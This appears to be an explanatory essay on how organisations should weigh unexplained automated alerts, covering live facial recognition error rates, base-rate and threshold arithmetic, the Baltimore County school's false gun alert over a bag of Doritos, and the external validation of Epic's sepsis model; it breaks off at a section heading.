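# Acting on AI alerts that cannot be explained: accountability, error correction and false alarms

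## What an unexplained alert is and how its errors are counted

An automated alert is a message from a computer system that a particular case may need action now. Schools receive alerts from software that searches camera images for guns, and hospitals receive them from programs that score patients' records for signs of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Welfare agencies use models that rate benefit claims for possible fraud, and armed forces use satellites and radar to warn of missiles. OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, scans its users' conversations for signs of violence.

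People who receive an alert often cannot find out its trigger, which is whatever in the input made the system raise it. Such an alert is opaque. Someone in charge must then decide whether to send armed officers, stop a payment or wake a president without knowing the reasons for the alert. An opaque alert may still be checkable, meaning that people can test its claim against other evidence in the time available. For example, a smoke detector does not show what set it off, but people can check the alarm by looking for a fire.

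### One alert, from camera to constable

Live facial recognition is a convenient first example because British police forces publish how they run it. The British Transport Police's *Overt Live Facial Recognition Policy* (2026) sets out the procedure for a railway pilot that began that February. An Authorising Officer approves the deployment, which has a watchlist of photographs of people the police or courts are looking for. Staff put up signs, and cameras film everyone who walks through a defined zone. The software turns each usable face into a mathematical representation and compares it with the watchlist.

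Each comparison yields a similarity score. Surrey Police's *Policy for the overt deployment of live facial recognition technology* defines an alert as what the application generates when that score exceeds the threshold setting. POST, the UK Parliament's research office, says that thresholds range from 0 to 1, that forces can adjust them, and that some police systems use 0.6. *MPS LFR Deployments 2026* (2026), from the Metropolitan Police, London's main force, lists a threshold of 0.64 for every deployment.

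The operator's alert contains the camera image, the watchlist image and some background on why the person may be of interest. The operator compares the two faces, allowing for the lighting and the system's known performance, then decides whether to approach the person and records the decision. The British Transport Police forbid any action based on an alert alone. However, the officer's conversation with the person is part of the assessment, so the police may stop an innocent passer-by before they learn of the mistake.

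Leaders make decisions in this chain well before the operator does. Whoever buys the system determines which errors it is prone to, and whoever sets the threshold decides in advance, for thousands of people, how many false alarms to accept for each danger caught. The railway policy warns that a watchlist that is too long may produce more alerts than the staff can handle. The policy also makes the Gold Commander, the senior officer in overall charge, responsible for being satisfied that operators have the right training and briefing. The last decision is how to respond to a single alert. On a station concourse, an operator makes that decision, while in a missile warning a head of state may have only minutes to make it.

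### Why recipients cannot learn the trigger

Nothing in that chain shows why one face scored 0.70 and another 0.50, partly because the model is so complex. *Beware of "Explanations" of AI* (Martens, Shmueli and colleagues, 2025) describes deep neural networks and even some older statistical methods as black boxes that people cannot interpret directly. Full access to the code would not help the customer much, because the developers cannot explain the scores either.

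With commercial secrecy, by contrast, somebody knows or could find out the reason for an alert but declines to give it. A vendor may withhold the inputs, their weights or the threshold to keep competitors from copying them. Martens and colleagues give the example of a bank that discloses its cut-off by telling a rejected applicant that an income above $3,000 would have secured the loan. Legal secrecy applies when a statute, a classification rule or a duty of confidence forbids disclosure, whatever the vendor prefers. An agency may also argue that fraudsters who knew the trigger would avoid it.

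The remedy depends on why the alert is unexplained. A buyer can negotiate access to a trade secret before signing the contract, and a court or a reviewer with security clearance can sometimes examine what the law keeps from the public. Neither step helps when the obstacle is the complexity of a neural network. Legal secrecy can also hide the evidence as well as the trigger, and then the recipient cannot check the alert.

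### Explanations, influential inputs and evidence

People in charge of alerts need to distinguish three things that "explanation" can mean. A causal explanation describes what produced the danger that the alert claims. In the railway example, it would describe how a wanted man came to be on the platform, which nobody needs to know in order to arrest him. A list of influential inputs identifies the features that moved the model's score, which might include the region around the eyes. The evidence that comes with an alert, such as a photograph or a chat log, is material that a person can examine directly. Here, the two photographs let the operator judge whether this is the same man.

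Martens and colleagues use credit scoring to illustrate the gap between the model and the world. The reason a system refused a loan may differ from the reason the applicant is a poor risk, because a model can predict well from a proxy that doesn't cause the outcome. Lists of inputs can be wrong about the model too, by citing a factor it never used. SHAP, a popular technique that assigns each input a share of the score, can produce different lists for the same case when run with different random seeds. And a company can pick the explanation it likes best, for example by mentioning the applicant's income and leaving out that a man with the same record would have got the loan.

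In their review *In Search of Verifiability*, Fok and Weld (2023) argued that explanations improve decisions only to the extent that they let people verify the answer. They gave the example of a maze. If an AI system states only that a route exists from entrance to exit, a person must either trust it or solve the maze. If the system also draws the route, the person can check it in seconds without needing to know how the software found it.

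Fok and Weld then sorted 29 experimental comparisons from earlier studies by whether the explanation let people verify the AI's answer. In the five where it did, people and AI together outperformed either alone. In 21 of the other 24, they did not. In the remaining three they did, but people did as well when they saw only the AI's answer and its confidence. Most of the failures involved explanations that listed influential inputs. However, Fok and Weld did the sorting themselves, after the studies' results were public, and the five successes came from mazes, trivia and reading questions, none of which required judging whether a stranger was dangerous.

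If a route drawn through the maze crosses a wall, that route is wrong, but another may still exist. Similarly, an operator who finds nothing in the picture that came with an alert has shown that the picture does not support the alert. Whether this also rules out the danger depends on how much of the scene the camera covered.

Whether an alert can be checked therefore depends on what it claims and when it is checked. A chat log can confirm that a user described a shooting but not whether the user intends one, so an alert that claims intent is far harder to check than one that claims a breach of the rules. A forecast of war next year may be impossible to check until it is too late for the answer to matter.

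Causes matter again once someone has to fix the problem. *Why enterprise AI needs diagnostic intelligence*, a data scientist's guest article for TechTarget, describes a delivery system whose estimated arrival times suddenly become erratic. The cause could be poor GPS signals, a change in the drivers' behaviour, or altered data from a mapping supplier. The article offers no measurements, but its example is useful. A dispatcher can phone the drivers and learn within minutes whether the vans are late, while the engineers may need days to find the cause.

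A check must also be able to overturn the alert. The South West Londoner reports that officers held Shaun Thompson for 30 minutes after facial recognition wrongly matched him to a watchlist. By his account, they demanded his fingerprints and threatened him with arrest even though he had shown them several identity documents, which made the match easy to check. That would be a clear case of automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output over other evidence.

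### Counting the errors

Every screened case falls into one of four groups. The figures in this table come from a made-up system that screens 100 million cases, of which 100 contain a real danger.

| | Danger present | Danger absent |
|---|---|---|
| **Alert raised** | Hit: 99 | False alarm: 100,000 |
| **No alert** | Miss: 1 | Correct silence: 99,899,900 |

A miss is a real danger for which the system raised no alert. When the system did raise one and nobody acted, the failure lies with people, and the term for it is an unheeded alert. Four ratios summarise the table:

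- base rate = (hits + misses) ÷ all cases
- sensitivity = hits ÷ (hits + misses)
- specificity = correct silences ÷ (correct silences + false alarms)
- precision = hits ÷ (hits + false alarms)

Sensitivity is the share of real dangers that raise an alert, here 99%. Specificity is the share of harmless cases that raise no alert, here 99.9%. Because the base rate of real dangers is one in a million, there are about 1,000 false alerts for each true one. Precision, which medical papers also call positive predictive value, is the share of alerts that are true, here 99 ÷ 100,099, or just under 0.1%. Overall accuracy is misleading when dangers are this rare, because a device that never raised an alert would be right in 99.9999% of cases and so score higher than the real system.

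People find this hard to believe, and Axelsson (1999), in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and its Implications for the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*, admitted to having been surprised by it too. His opening example is a medical test that is right 99% of the time for the sick and the healthy alike, for a disease that affects one person in 10,000. A patient who tests positive has about a 1% chance of being ill. Written as a formula, with p for the base rate:

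precision = (p × sensitivity) ÷ (p × sensitivity + (1 − p) × (1 − specificity))

When p is tiny, the second term in the denominator can be much larger than the first. Axelsson calculated the effect for a small computer network that writes a million log records a day, about 20 of which, on his assumptions, stem from break-ins. If a detector flags all 20 and raises a false alarm on one harmless record in 100,000, two thirds of its alarms are genuine. If it flags only 70% of them, the share falls to 58%. But if the false-alarm rate rises to one in 1,000, precision falls to about 2%, even with perfect detection. So for buyers comparing products that detect rare dangers, the false-alarm rate matters more than the share of dangers caught.

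In 1999, Axelsson guessed that a security officer with such a detector would soon learn to ignore it. Hospital staff and others call this alert fatigue. After many false or useless alerts, people pay less attention to later ones and ignore some of them.

Raising the threshold reduces false alarms but adds misses, and lowering it does the reverse. The National Research Council's *The Polygraph and Lie Detection* (2003), a study of lie-detector screening by the US National Academies, identifies accuracy, threshold and base rate as the factors that determine how often each error occurs. A leader who sets the threshold still has to take the accuracy and base rate as given.

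Published error rates use different denominators. On 18 March 2026 the London cameras at Wood Green raised 22 alerts, of which the Metropolitan Police classed two, or 9%, as false. The force's table gives a false alert rate of 0.006%, because it divides the two by the 31,360 faces that passed the cameras. Both figures are correct. The smaller is more useful to a shopper who wonders about the risk of a wrongful stop, while an officer looking at an alert needs the larger. Wood Green was worse than usual, as most of the year's deployments recorded no false alerts. Press reports also use different denominators. The South West Londoner puts the force's rate for 2025 at 0.56%, which can only be a share of alerts, while the BBC's *'No arrests from false facial recognition alerts'* reports 0.0003% of faces.

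Two London pilots show how the base rate affects precision. Big Brother Watch's *1 false alert, 0 matches by facial recognition cameras at London stations* (2026) reports that the railway pilot scanned over 330,000 faces and produced one false alert and no correct ones. Big Brother Watch campaigns against the technology and took the figures from the newspaper *Metro*. The Metropolitan Police's *Met makes one arrest every 35 minutes during live facial recognition pilot* also reports one false alert, among more than 470,000 people in Croydon, south London. The false-alarm rates are nearly the same, at about three per million on the railway and two per million in Croydon. Yet the Croydon pilot led to 37 arrests for breach of court conditions alone. If each of those arrests followed a true alert, precision was at least 97% in Croydon, compared with zero on the railway.

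The figures are as consistent with the cameras missing people on the railway's watchlist as with few such people passing through its stations. The railway force notes in its own policy that crowds can increase misses. Nobody can tell which explanation is right from a count of alerts, and the London deployment record has no column for misses either. Sensitivity has to be measured another way, for instance with volunteers whose faces the police add to the watchlist and who then walk past the cameras.

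False alarms are easier to count before a system is put into use. In a silent trial, an organisation runs the system on live data, hides its alerts from everyone who might act on them, and later compares the alerts with what happened. This measures the system's precision at the site's actual base rate before an error has harmed anyone.

### When an alert justifies a response

Precision tells a leader how likely an alert is to be true. Whether that is likely enough depends on the stakes. Let p now be the probability that the danger is real, given the alert and whatever else people know. Let C be the cost of responding to a false alarm and B the loss avoided by responding to a true one. Responding gains B with probability p and wastes C with probability 1 − p, so it is worth doing when

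p × B > (1 − p) × C, which rearranges to p > C ÷ (C + B).

The rule comes from medicine, where Pauker and Kassirer used it to say when a doctor should treat a patient whose diagnosis is uncertain. *The threshold model revisited* (Djulbegovic, Hozo and colleagues, 2018) sets out Pauker and Kassirer's derivation from four outcomes. The benefit B is how much better off treatment makes a sick patient, and the harm H is how much worse off it makes a healthy one. Setting the expected value of treating equal to that of not treating gives a threshold of 1 ÷ (1 + B/H), the same expression with H in place of C.

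If C is 1 and B is 500, the threshold is 1 ÷ 501, or about 0.2%. Only 0.1% of the imaginary system's alerts are true, so responding fully to each one is a mistake, even though the danger is 500 times worse than a false alarm. Over the 100 million cases, the organisation would lose 100,000 to false alarms to avoid losses of 49,500.

The answer changes if someone can quickly check an alert before responding. Suppose that a check costs 0.05, takes no time that matters and always reveals the truth. Checking all 100,099 alerts costs about 5,000, and the 49,500 can still be saved. *The threshold approach to clinical decision making* (1980), by Pauker and Kassirer, describes two thresholds for such cases, one above which a test is worthwhile and a higher one above which the doctor should treat without testing. Here, a check is worthwhile once the probability passes 0.01%, and it remains better than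 an immediate response until the probability reaches 95%. The 0.2% threshold matters only when nobody can check. A leader with a low-cost, reliable check hardly needs to know the precision of the alerts, since checking first is best across nearly the whole range.

Real checks are slower and less reliable. If a check misses no real dangers but clears only half of the false alarms, the other 50,000 still set off a full response and the scheme loses money. It breaks even when the check clears about 56% of the false alarms. Delay also does harm, which in a school or a missile base may outweigh everything else in the calculation.

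The rule can also be used in reverse, to work out from a threshold how someone weighs the two kinds of error. *Extensions to decision curve analysis*, a paper on evaluating medical tests, gives the example of a man who would accept a prostate biopsy only if his risk of cancer were at least 20%. He is treating a missed cancer as four times as bad as an unnecessary biopsy, even if he has never thought of it that way. An agency's threshold implies the same kind of judgement, but only if its scores are real probabilities. A similarity score of 0.64 does not mean a 64% chance of a match, so a police force has to count outcomes to find out what its threshold implies.

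The formula does not account for who bears each harm. Djulbegovic and colleagues add a term for patients who mind the harms of treatment more than the harms of the disease, which raises their threshold. This works because the same person runs both risks and can say how they compare. With police alerts, a false alarm harms a passer-by and a hit benefits a possible future victim, but neither sets the threshold. The harms may also fall unevenly. The BBC reports that eight of ten false alerts in London involved people from black ethnic backgrounds. The police force called the sample very small and the imbalance not statistically significant. The sample is small, but if false alerts were random among the people scanned, eight or more out of ten would be unsurprising only if close to half of those people were black.

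What an organisation counts as harm matters as much as who bears it. The Metropolitan Police says in a press statement, *Met wins judicial review over use of live facial recognition*, that three million faces produced 12 false alerts in a year and that none led to an arrest. Those figures would not show what Thompson describes, half an hour in the street under threat of arrest.

The rule also does not distinguish between reversible and irreversible actions. An agency that stops a payment by mistake can release it later with an apology and interest, although the family may have missed the rent by then, but nobody can recall a bullet or a missile. Acting irreversibly also gives up any better evidence that would have arrived in the next few minutes, and the cost C has to include that loss. A reversible step, such as locking a door or assigning a second reviewer to the case, can be right at a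 probability far too low to justify an irreversible one.

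## School gun detection: a cancelled alert that still brought armed police

At Kenwood High School in Baltimore County, Maryland, an AI system mistook a bag of Doritos for a gun. Three officials looked at the picture sent with the alert and cancelled it within about two minutes, but armed police arrived seventeen minutes later and detained four teenagers who were waiting for a lift home from football practice. Gun alerts ought to be among the easier opaque alerts to handle, because they come with a picture that anyone can look at.

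The alert came from Gun Detect, a product of Omnilert, a security company in Virginia. According to *What is Omnilalert?* (Matthews, 2026), the software examines footage from a school's existing cameras for objects that resemble firearms and estimates how likely each is to be a threat. If the estimate passes a set threshold, Omnilert's monitoring staff look at the image and decide whether to forward it. The county's schools began using the system in 2023. The Baltimore Banner reports that the contract is for three years and worth $2.6 million.

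According to Baltimore County Public Schools' *October 28, 2025 Staff and Community Update* (2025), trained staff in the district's Department of School Safety should either validate an alert and notify the police, or cancel it, in which case no one should do anything more. Principals and other staff also receive the alerts and cancellations, but only "for awareness purposes".

### The evening of 20 October 2025

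The district published its timeline eight days after the incident. The students sued on 17 November 2026. The time of dispatch given in *AI Flags Bag of Doritos as Gun* (International Business Times UK) comes from their complaint.

| Time | Event | Source |
|---|---|---|
| 7:04 p.m. | Omnilert's alert goes out for review | Baltimore County Public Schools |
| 7:05–7:06 | Two school safety officials and a police representative review the alert and cancel it | Baltimore County Public Schools |
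| 7:17 | The principal reports the alert to the school resource officer, a police officer assigned to the school, who calls the local precinct because it is after hours | Baltimore County Public Schools |
| 7:21 | Police dispatch officers | Complaint only, via International Business Times UK |
| 7:23 | The first officer arrives | Baltimore County Public Schools |

Omnilert's reviewers had already seen the image and passed it on. A spokesperson later said the image closely resembled a gun, according to CBS News' *Baltimore County students sue over AI system*.

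Some important details come only from the students' complaint, which no court has ruled on. The students allege that the principal sent the resource officer a screenshot of the original alert, that he forwarded it to the precinct, and that officers, many with guns drawn, ordered all four students to their knees, then handcuffed and searched them. Body-camera footage supports much of this. WMAR-2 News' *Students sue Baltimore County schools, police* reports that the footage shows officers handcuffing and searching the students, although CBS News mentions a search of only one. CBS News also places the cancellation after the search, which is almost certainly a mistake, since the district, Omnilert and the students' lawyers all say it came within minutes of the alert.

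Nobody fired a shot, and the officers found no weapon. According to the complaint, the principal then texted colleagues that the suspected gun had been a bag of chips and added four laughing emojis. One student's grandfather told the Banner that a month later his grandson was in therapy and avoided the benches where police had found him.

### Why the cancellation did not stop the police

Maryland's Office of the Inspector General for Education, a state watchdog, investigated the incident and reported its findings in November 2025. According to the Banner's account, the principal opened the alert from a text message, followed a link to the video and paused it to enlarge the image. The investigators thought someone zooming in on a phone screen could easily overlook the text announcing the cancellation. The principal told them she noticed it only after watching the video, trying to contact safety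 staff and hearing from police that they had cleared the school grounds.

Omnilert says that everyone who received the alert was also notified of the cancellation. That may well be true, since a message can reach a phone without its owner noticing. The complaint says the principal never acknowledged the notice. If the system tracks acknowledgements, someone could have seen that she might still believe there was a gun, and phoned her.

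Lon Engel, a lawyer for the students, gave a different account to WMAR-2 News, saying that the principal had overridden the cancellation and asking whether she had the authority to do so. If she overlooked the notice, the district needs to make cancellations harder to miss, but if she saw it and disagreed, the district needs a rule about whose judgement prevails.

The district's procedure was weak on both counts. It gave the decision to the Department of School Safety, but it also sent the principal a picture of a student apparently holding a gun, which she was supposed to treat as information only. Few principals would see such a picture and do nothing. The school resource officer was an obvious person to tell, and once she told him, the alert had a second route to the police that bypassed the people who had cancelled it.

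The cancellation also took effect only inside Omnilert's system, and a screenshot of an alert does not update when the alert's status changes. Officers set off in response to what the district calls "a report of a suspicious person with a weapon". This sounded like something a witness had seen, although the original alert had only flagged a possible gun for staff to review, and that gun had since been ruled out. A report from a principal can also look like independent confirmation of an earlier alert, but in this case both were based on the same footage.

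The police department had enough information to stop the response. Fifteen people received the alert, ten of whom worked for the department, and the department's representative had helped to cancel it. Police said afterwards that the officers had "responded appropriately and proportionally" to the information they had at the time. That may be fair to the officers who drove to the school, but it does not explain why their department failed to tell them that the alert had been cancelled.

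In *AI mistook a bag of chips for a gun*, Kelleher quotes Len Kamdang, another of the students' lawyers, as saying that people had "allowed AI to substitute for their judgment". This would fairly describe the responding officers if, as the students allege, they had the picture and did not review it before drawing their guns. It fits the principal less well, because she did examine the footage, and Omnilert's reviewer had also taken the object for a possible gun. The officials who cancelled the alert also used their judgement, and were right, but no one else had to follow their decision.

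### What the Inspector General recommended

District officials told the investigators that administrators had received in-person training before the system went live. The investigators could not verify this because nobody supplied attendance logs. They found that staff had held only a few meetings about the alerts and that nobody had received individual training.

The Inspector General recommended that the safety office review how many people receive alerts, and that staff view them in Omnilert's app instead of relying on text messages, so that everyone sees the same format. The Inspector General also recommended that executive staff and police train on the alert procedures twice a year. WMAR-2 News' *State officials say AI system didn't discriminate based on color* reports that the district loses control of the alert notifications once police are involved, which helps to explain the incident.

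If fewer people received alerts, fewer could start a response on their own. This would have helped at Kenwood only if the principal had been removed from the list, and a principal has good reason to want to know about a possible gun at her school. Moving everyone to the app should help if it displays the word "cancelled" on the picture itself, though a screenshot taken before the cancellation would still look like a live alert.

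The *Omnilert* page of the Lawyers' Committee for Civil Rights Under Law, written by lawyers for the students, proposes a remedy closer to where the failure occurred. Police dispatch systems would log cancellations automatically. Dispatchers would have to verify an alert's status before sending anyone, and tell responding officers when a call had originated with an AI alert. No one could override a cancellation without the designated reviewers' agreement. At Kenwood, a dispatcher following these rules would have had four minutes, between 7:17 and 7:21, to find a cancellation that was by then over ten minutes old. The rules would work only if the precinct recognised the call as an Omnilert alert.

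The district said the Inspector General's report affirmed its account, and it agreed to adopt the recommendations. It retrained administrators and police partners that November and reminded school resource officers of the after-hours procedure. It did not concede that the alert had been a failure. The superintendent at the time said the program had done what it was supposed to do by sending a signal for people to examine.

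Omnilert took the same view at first. A spokesperson said the company's involvement had ended once its system marked the event as resolved, and that the system had "operated as designed". After the students sued, the company said the incident should not have happened, apologised for the fear it had caused, and stated that "a canceled alert must stay canceled". Its system could not keep an alert cancelled once someone had copied the picture. The students are seeking damages and an order barring the county from using Gun Detect, or anything comparable, until it has adequate procedures for verifying alerts, communicating cancellations and training staff.

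### Conflicting accounts of the trigger

People could see that the student was holding a bag without knowing what had triggered the alert, but preventing similar alerts requires knowing the trigger, and the public accounts of it conflict. The Inspector General concluded that the software had reacted to the movement of the student's hand, including its position and angle, and had not detected the bag itself as a threat. The investigators described an unidentified item that stuck out slightly beyond the fingers, near the hip or pocket. An Omnilert spokesperson said that the lighting on the bag and other issues with the image had made the bag look like a gun. When police showed the student the picture, he disagreed that the bag looked like a gun.

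Matthews adds the object's "reflective properties" to the Inspector General's list, which would bring the two accounts closer together. *Newsweek* discloses that it used an AI assistant to produce that article. The report passages the Banner quotes mention only the hand and the item in it.

Both accounts plausibly describe the picture, but neither establishes which part of it affected the software's score. An engineer could test this by altering the footage. If dimming the reflection while leaving the hand unchanged made the alert disappear, that would support the company's account. If straightening the wrist made it disappear, that would support the Inspector General's account. The quoted passages do not describe such a test. A public-records request on MuckRock's *Omnilert Information Request* page asked for any algorithm or code behind the software, but permission to run the system on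 altered footage would probably reveal more than the code.

The right correction depends on why the software raised the alert. If lighting was the cause, the district could move cameras or improve the lamps outside the school. Neither would help if the software reacts to a hand held near the hip. Omnilert could then retrain it on thousands of pictures of people holding phones, keys and snacks at that height, but people also carry real guns there, so the retrained software might miss some of them. A fix based on the wrong explanation could make the system worse at finding guns without reducing false alarms. Even if the corrected software raised no alert on the Kenwood footage, that would not prove much, because the next foil wrapper will catch the light differently.

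Students cannot do much to avoid such alerts either. The district had warned people not to bring objects that look like weapons to school. Students can leave toy guns at home, but they still have to hold ordinary objects, which can also trigger an alert.

The uncertainty also affects the question of race. All four students are Black, and the Inspector General found no bias. According to the Banner, this was because the software considers neither race nor gender and focuses only on a moving object. That does not rule out bias, because software that never receives a person's race can still make more errors with one group than another. For example, the contrast between a hand and a shiny object varies with skin tone, and the student's grandfather raised a concern about people with dark skin. Comparing false-alarm rates for different groups under similar conditions would test this. The grandfather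 also asked whether the principal would have called the police about white students, which examining the software cannot answer.

### A score of 90% and a rate below 1%

According to the complaint, the software gave the Kenwood alert a confidence rating of 90%. The Inspector General found that fewer than 1% of the alerts forwarded to the district between November 2023 and November 2025 required anyone to notify the police. These figures don't contradict each other because they measure different things.

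Like a facial recognition score, a gun detector's rating of 90% is not necessarily the probability that an alert is real. Engineers call a score calibrated if about 90 out of every 100 alerts rated 90% are real. Poor calibration often arises because developers train and test detectors on images in which guns are common, whereas guns hardly ever appear on school cameras.

An invented example shows how much the rarity of guns can matter. Suppose that half of the test images contained a gun and that, among images scoring 90%, guns outnumbered harmless objects by nine to one. A 90% score then multiplies the odds of a gun by nine. If only one object in 10,000 at a school is a gun, the odds before scoring are 1 to 9,999. A 90% score raises them to 9 to 9,999, a probability of about 0.09%, even though the software performs as well as it did in the test.

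The Kenwood alert may also have been stronger than most. The 1% figure covers all forwarded alerts, and those with high scores could be right much more often than the rest. To find out how often a 90% rating is correct in Baltimore County, someone would have to collect the alerts that scored around 90% and count how many showed a gun. Until then, a principal who sees the rating on her phone has no good reason to read it as a 90% chance that there is a gun.

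The Inspector General's figure of more than 99% counts alerts that required no police, not false alerts. The New Republic's *Cops Detained Teens at Gunpoint After AI Misidentified Bag of Chips* reports it as the share of alerts that were false, and WSVN's *Maryland high students filed lawsuit after chips bag triggered armed police response* attributes the same reading to the lawsuit. People decide whether an alert requires police, but whether it was false depends on what the object was. Matthews notes that some alerts involved replica weapons or objects that warranted a closer look. A holstered pistol on a police officer's belt would be a correct detection that required no call to the police. A real gun that reviewers mistook for a phone would also count as an alert that required no police.

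Precision also depends on whether an alert is taken to mean that an object looks like a firearm or that a student is armed. An alert triggered by a realistic toy gun is correct in the first sense but false in the second. Omnilert says its system sends people anything that could be a firearm, which is the weaker meaning, but the officers who reached Kenwood were responding to the claim that a student was armed.

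The Inspector General found that Omnilert's staff filtered out 96% of the objects that the software flagged before the district saw any alerts. If fewer than 1% of the remaining 4% required police, then fewer than one in 2,500 of the original flags did.

Engel told WMAR-2 News that the county has 12 false positives a day. The figure comes from one side of a lawsuit, but it would amount to nearly 8,800 over two years, which is consistent with the Banner's report that staff have received thousands of alerts. Across the 9,500 cameras counted by the Inspector General, it would average about one false alert per camera every two years. A detector can therefore rarely raise a false alert at any one camera and still produce them every day across a district.

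Twelve alerts a day, spread evenly over the county's 165 schools, is about one per school every two weeks. Reviewers in the central office would see enough alerts to learn to recognise harmless ones, although they would also be most at risk of alert fatigue. A principal would see few and might well take each for an emergency. This difference in experience supports the district's decision to leave the judgement to the central office, and it makes the separate route from principal to police harder to defend.

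### A missed gun and a mistaken clarinet

Omnilert defends its low threshold for sending images to reviewers by saying that "missing a real gun is the worst possible outcome". It has also been accused of missing one at Antioch High School in Nashville, Tennessee, where a 17-year-old killed a 16-year-old student and then himself in January 2025. Matthews reports that in May 2026 a student injured in the attack sued Omnilert and the company that installed and maintained its system there. The student alleges that the software was running but failed to identify the handgun before the shooting began, and that Omnilert had not adequately disclosed how far detection depends on camera placement, lighting, distance and the visibility of the weapon. The court has not yet established these allegations.

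Human reviewers could not have corrected the software's miss at Antioch, because they see only what the software flags. Each stage of review can remove false alarms, but it can also reject real guns, and no later stage can recover them. Suppose that the software detects 80% of visible guns, the company's reviewers pass on 95% of those and the school's staff validate 95% of what reaches them. Together they catch 0.80 × 0.95 × 0.95, or about 72%, of visible guns. Buyers who hear that people check every alert may wrongly believe that this protects them from missed guns as well as false alarms.

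Reviewers do not always stop false alarms either. In December 2025, a Florida middle school went into lockdown after ZeroEyes sent an alert about a student who was holding a clarinet like a rifle. ZeroEyes, a competitor of Omnilert that also has people examine images before it sends an alert, defended its decision.

A second reviewer helps more when the two reviewers make their mistakes independently. If each wrongly confirms a gun in 10% of harmless images and their errors are unrelated, both will make this mistake on only 1% of them. But if a clarinet looks like a rifle from one camera, the second reviewer is likely to make the same mistake as the first. A different camera angle or a call to a nearby teacher would provide new evidence, while enlarging the same frame would not.

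The Kenwood officials judged the same alert better than Omnilert's reviewer did, so a second look at one picture can still be worthwhile. They also had a different task. Omnilert's reviewer had to decide whether the object could be a gun and was supposed to pass on doubtful cases, while the officials had to decide whether to call the police. A cautious first reviewer makes sense as long as the second reviewer's decision is final, which it was not at Kenwood.

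### Evidence that the systems work

There is little independent evidence on whether gun detection makes schools safer. The Inspector General's percentages come from outside the company, but they cover what happened after the software raised an alert and don't measure how many guns passed the cameras without one. Julian Jones, a county councilman, said that the district and the police had shared examples in which the system helped to prevent bad outcomes. The district published his remark without describing the examples, so outsiders cannot judge whether staff would have discovered the problems without the system.

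Omnilert has also made two claims about its product that are in tension. The New Republic quotes the company as saying that the software "distinguishes guns from inert objects", such as phones and hand tools, which reduces false positives. Since the Kenwood incident, the company has stressed that the system sends people anything that could be a firearm. Both claims may be true at some threshold, but a buyer needs to know how many guns the system catches and how many false alarms it raises at the threshold the school will use.

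Maryland has begun a two-year study of ways to detect deadly weapons in public middle and high schools and report them rapidly to the police, according to the Maryland Center for School Safety's *MCSS Interim Report 2025* (2025). The published reports will leave out specific information about individual schools and school systems, which state law protects, so parents in Baltimore County will not learn from them how well their schools' cameras perform.

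A district could test its own system. Once they had warned the police and everyone else on the alert list, staff could carry dummy guns past the cameras after hours, in different light and at different distances, and count how often the system sent an alert. They could also cancel a test alert and check ten minutes later who still thought it was active.

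## Hospital sepsis alerts

A sepsis alert warns doctors and nurses that a patient has, or will soon have, an infection that is damaging the organs. No quick test can confirm whether the alert is right. Hospitals want such alerts because sepsis is common and delay is dangerous. One in three patients who die in US hospitals has sepsis, according to a Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) figure cited in the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*. *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions* (Dutta, McMurry and colleagues, 2026) cites research that links each hour's delay in treatment to a 4% increase in mortality.

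The early signs of sepsis, such as fever, a fast pulse and confusion, can all have other causes. Tom Valley, an intensive-care doctor quoted in the University of Michigan's *Widely used AI tool for early sepsis detection* (2024), says it can be very hard to tell which patients with an infection can go home with antibiotics and which may need intensive care. A clinician can examine the patient and order blood tests, but blood cultures, which show whether bacteria are growing, usually take a day or more. If the alert is a forecast, a reassuring examination does not refute it, since the patient may deteriorate that evening. An examination may therefore provide good evidence that a sepsis alert is right, but seldom enough evidence to rule it out.

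### Epic's first model at Michigan

Epic Systems supplies electronic records to more than half of US hospitals. In 2018 it released the Epic Sepsis Model, which calculates a risk score for each patient every 15 minutes. The first version was a logistic regression, a formula that adds up weighted items from the record and converts the total into a score. Hundreds of hospitals adopted the model, and Michigan Medicine, the University of Michigan's health system, licensed it. Healthcare Innovation's *Sparking Debate, Researchers Question Validity of Epic's Sepsis Prediction Model* reports, citing *Wired*, that Epic told customers the model was highly accurate, although nobody had independently validated it.

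Wong, Otles and colleagues (2021), in *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, did so with the records of 27,697 Michigan patients, who had 38,455 hospital stays between December 2018 and October 2019. Their definition of sepsis combined two standards. One was the CDC's surveillance criteria, and the other was a diagnosis code accompanied by two signs of inflammation and one of organ dysfunction within six hours of one another. Sepsis occurred in 2,552 stays, or 7%. If a score of 6 or more raises an alert, the totals in the paper's abstract give these counts:

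| | Sepsis | No sepsis |
|---|---|---|
| **Alert raised** | 843 | 6,128 |
| **No alert** | 1,709 | 29,775 |

The model raised an alert in 18% of hospital stays but missed two thirds of the sepsis cases. Of the stays with an alert, 12% involved sepsis.

Karandeep Singh, who led the research, said that staff who examined each patient only at the first alert would have to see eight patients to find one with sepsis. Healthcare Innovation gives 15 for what seems to be the same strategy. Neither source explains the difference, but the counts above support Singh's figure. Staff would have to see 109 patients to find one if they re-examined patients every time the score passed the threshold, looking for sepsis that would begin within four hours. At ten minutes per examination, eight patients would take 80 minutes and 109 would take about 18 hours.

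Most of the 843 patients with sepsis whom the model caught received timely antibiotics anyway. Only 183 did not, so staff would have examined 38 flagged patients for each one whose treatment was late. About 40% of the patients with sepsis whom the model missed, some 680 people, had not received timely antibiotics either. The model therefore flagged roughly a fifth of all the patients whose treatment was late.

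Epic disputed the conclusions. A spokesperson said the system had helped clinicians save thousands of lives, and objected that the Michigan team had set a low threshold, which would be expected to produce more false alarms. The objection about false alarms is correct, but a higher threshold could only have added to the 1,709 misses. The team also reported the area under the curve (AUC), which does not depend on the threshold. AUC is the probability that a model gives a randomly chosen patient with sepsis a higher score than a randomly chosen patient without it, so 0.5 is no better than chance. Epic had reported an AUC of 0.76 to 0.83, and the Michigan team measured 0.63.

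Singh attributed the gap to what Epic had trained the model to predict, not to a miscalculation. Epic had used cases that hospitals billed as sepsis, although billing practices vary. It had also dated the onset of sepsis to when a clinician intervened, for example by ordering antibiotics. A model trained this way learns to predict when clinicians will recognise sepsis, and it cannot learn from the cases they miss.

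A later Michigan team, which included Valley, tested this on the scores of 77,000 hospitalised adults. The AUC was 0.87 with predictions from the whole stay, 0.62 with only the data recorded before a patient met the criteria for sepsis, and 0.53 with only the data from before a doctor ordered a blood culture. The model's scores apparently reflected the doctors' own suspicion, through the tests and drugs they ordered. A doctor who was already worried might have taken an alert for a second opinion, much as the police at Kenwood could have taken the principal's report for independent confirmation.

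### What Epic changed

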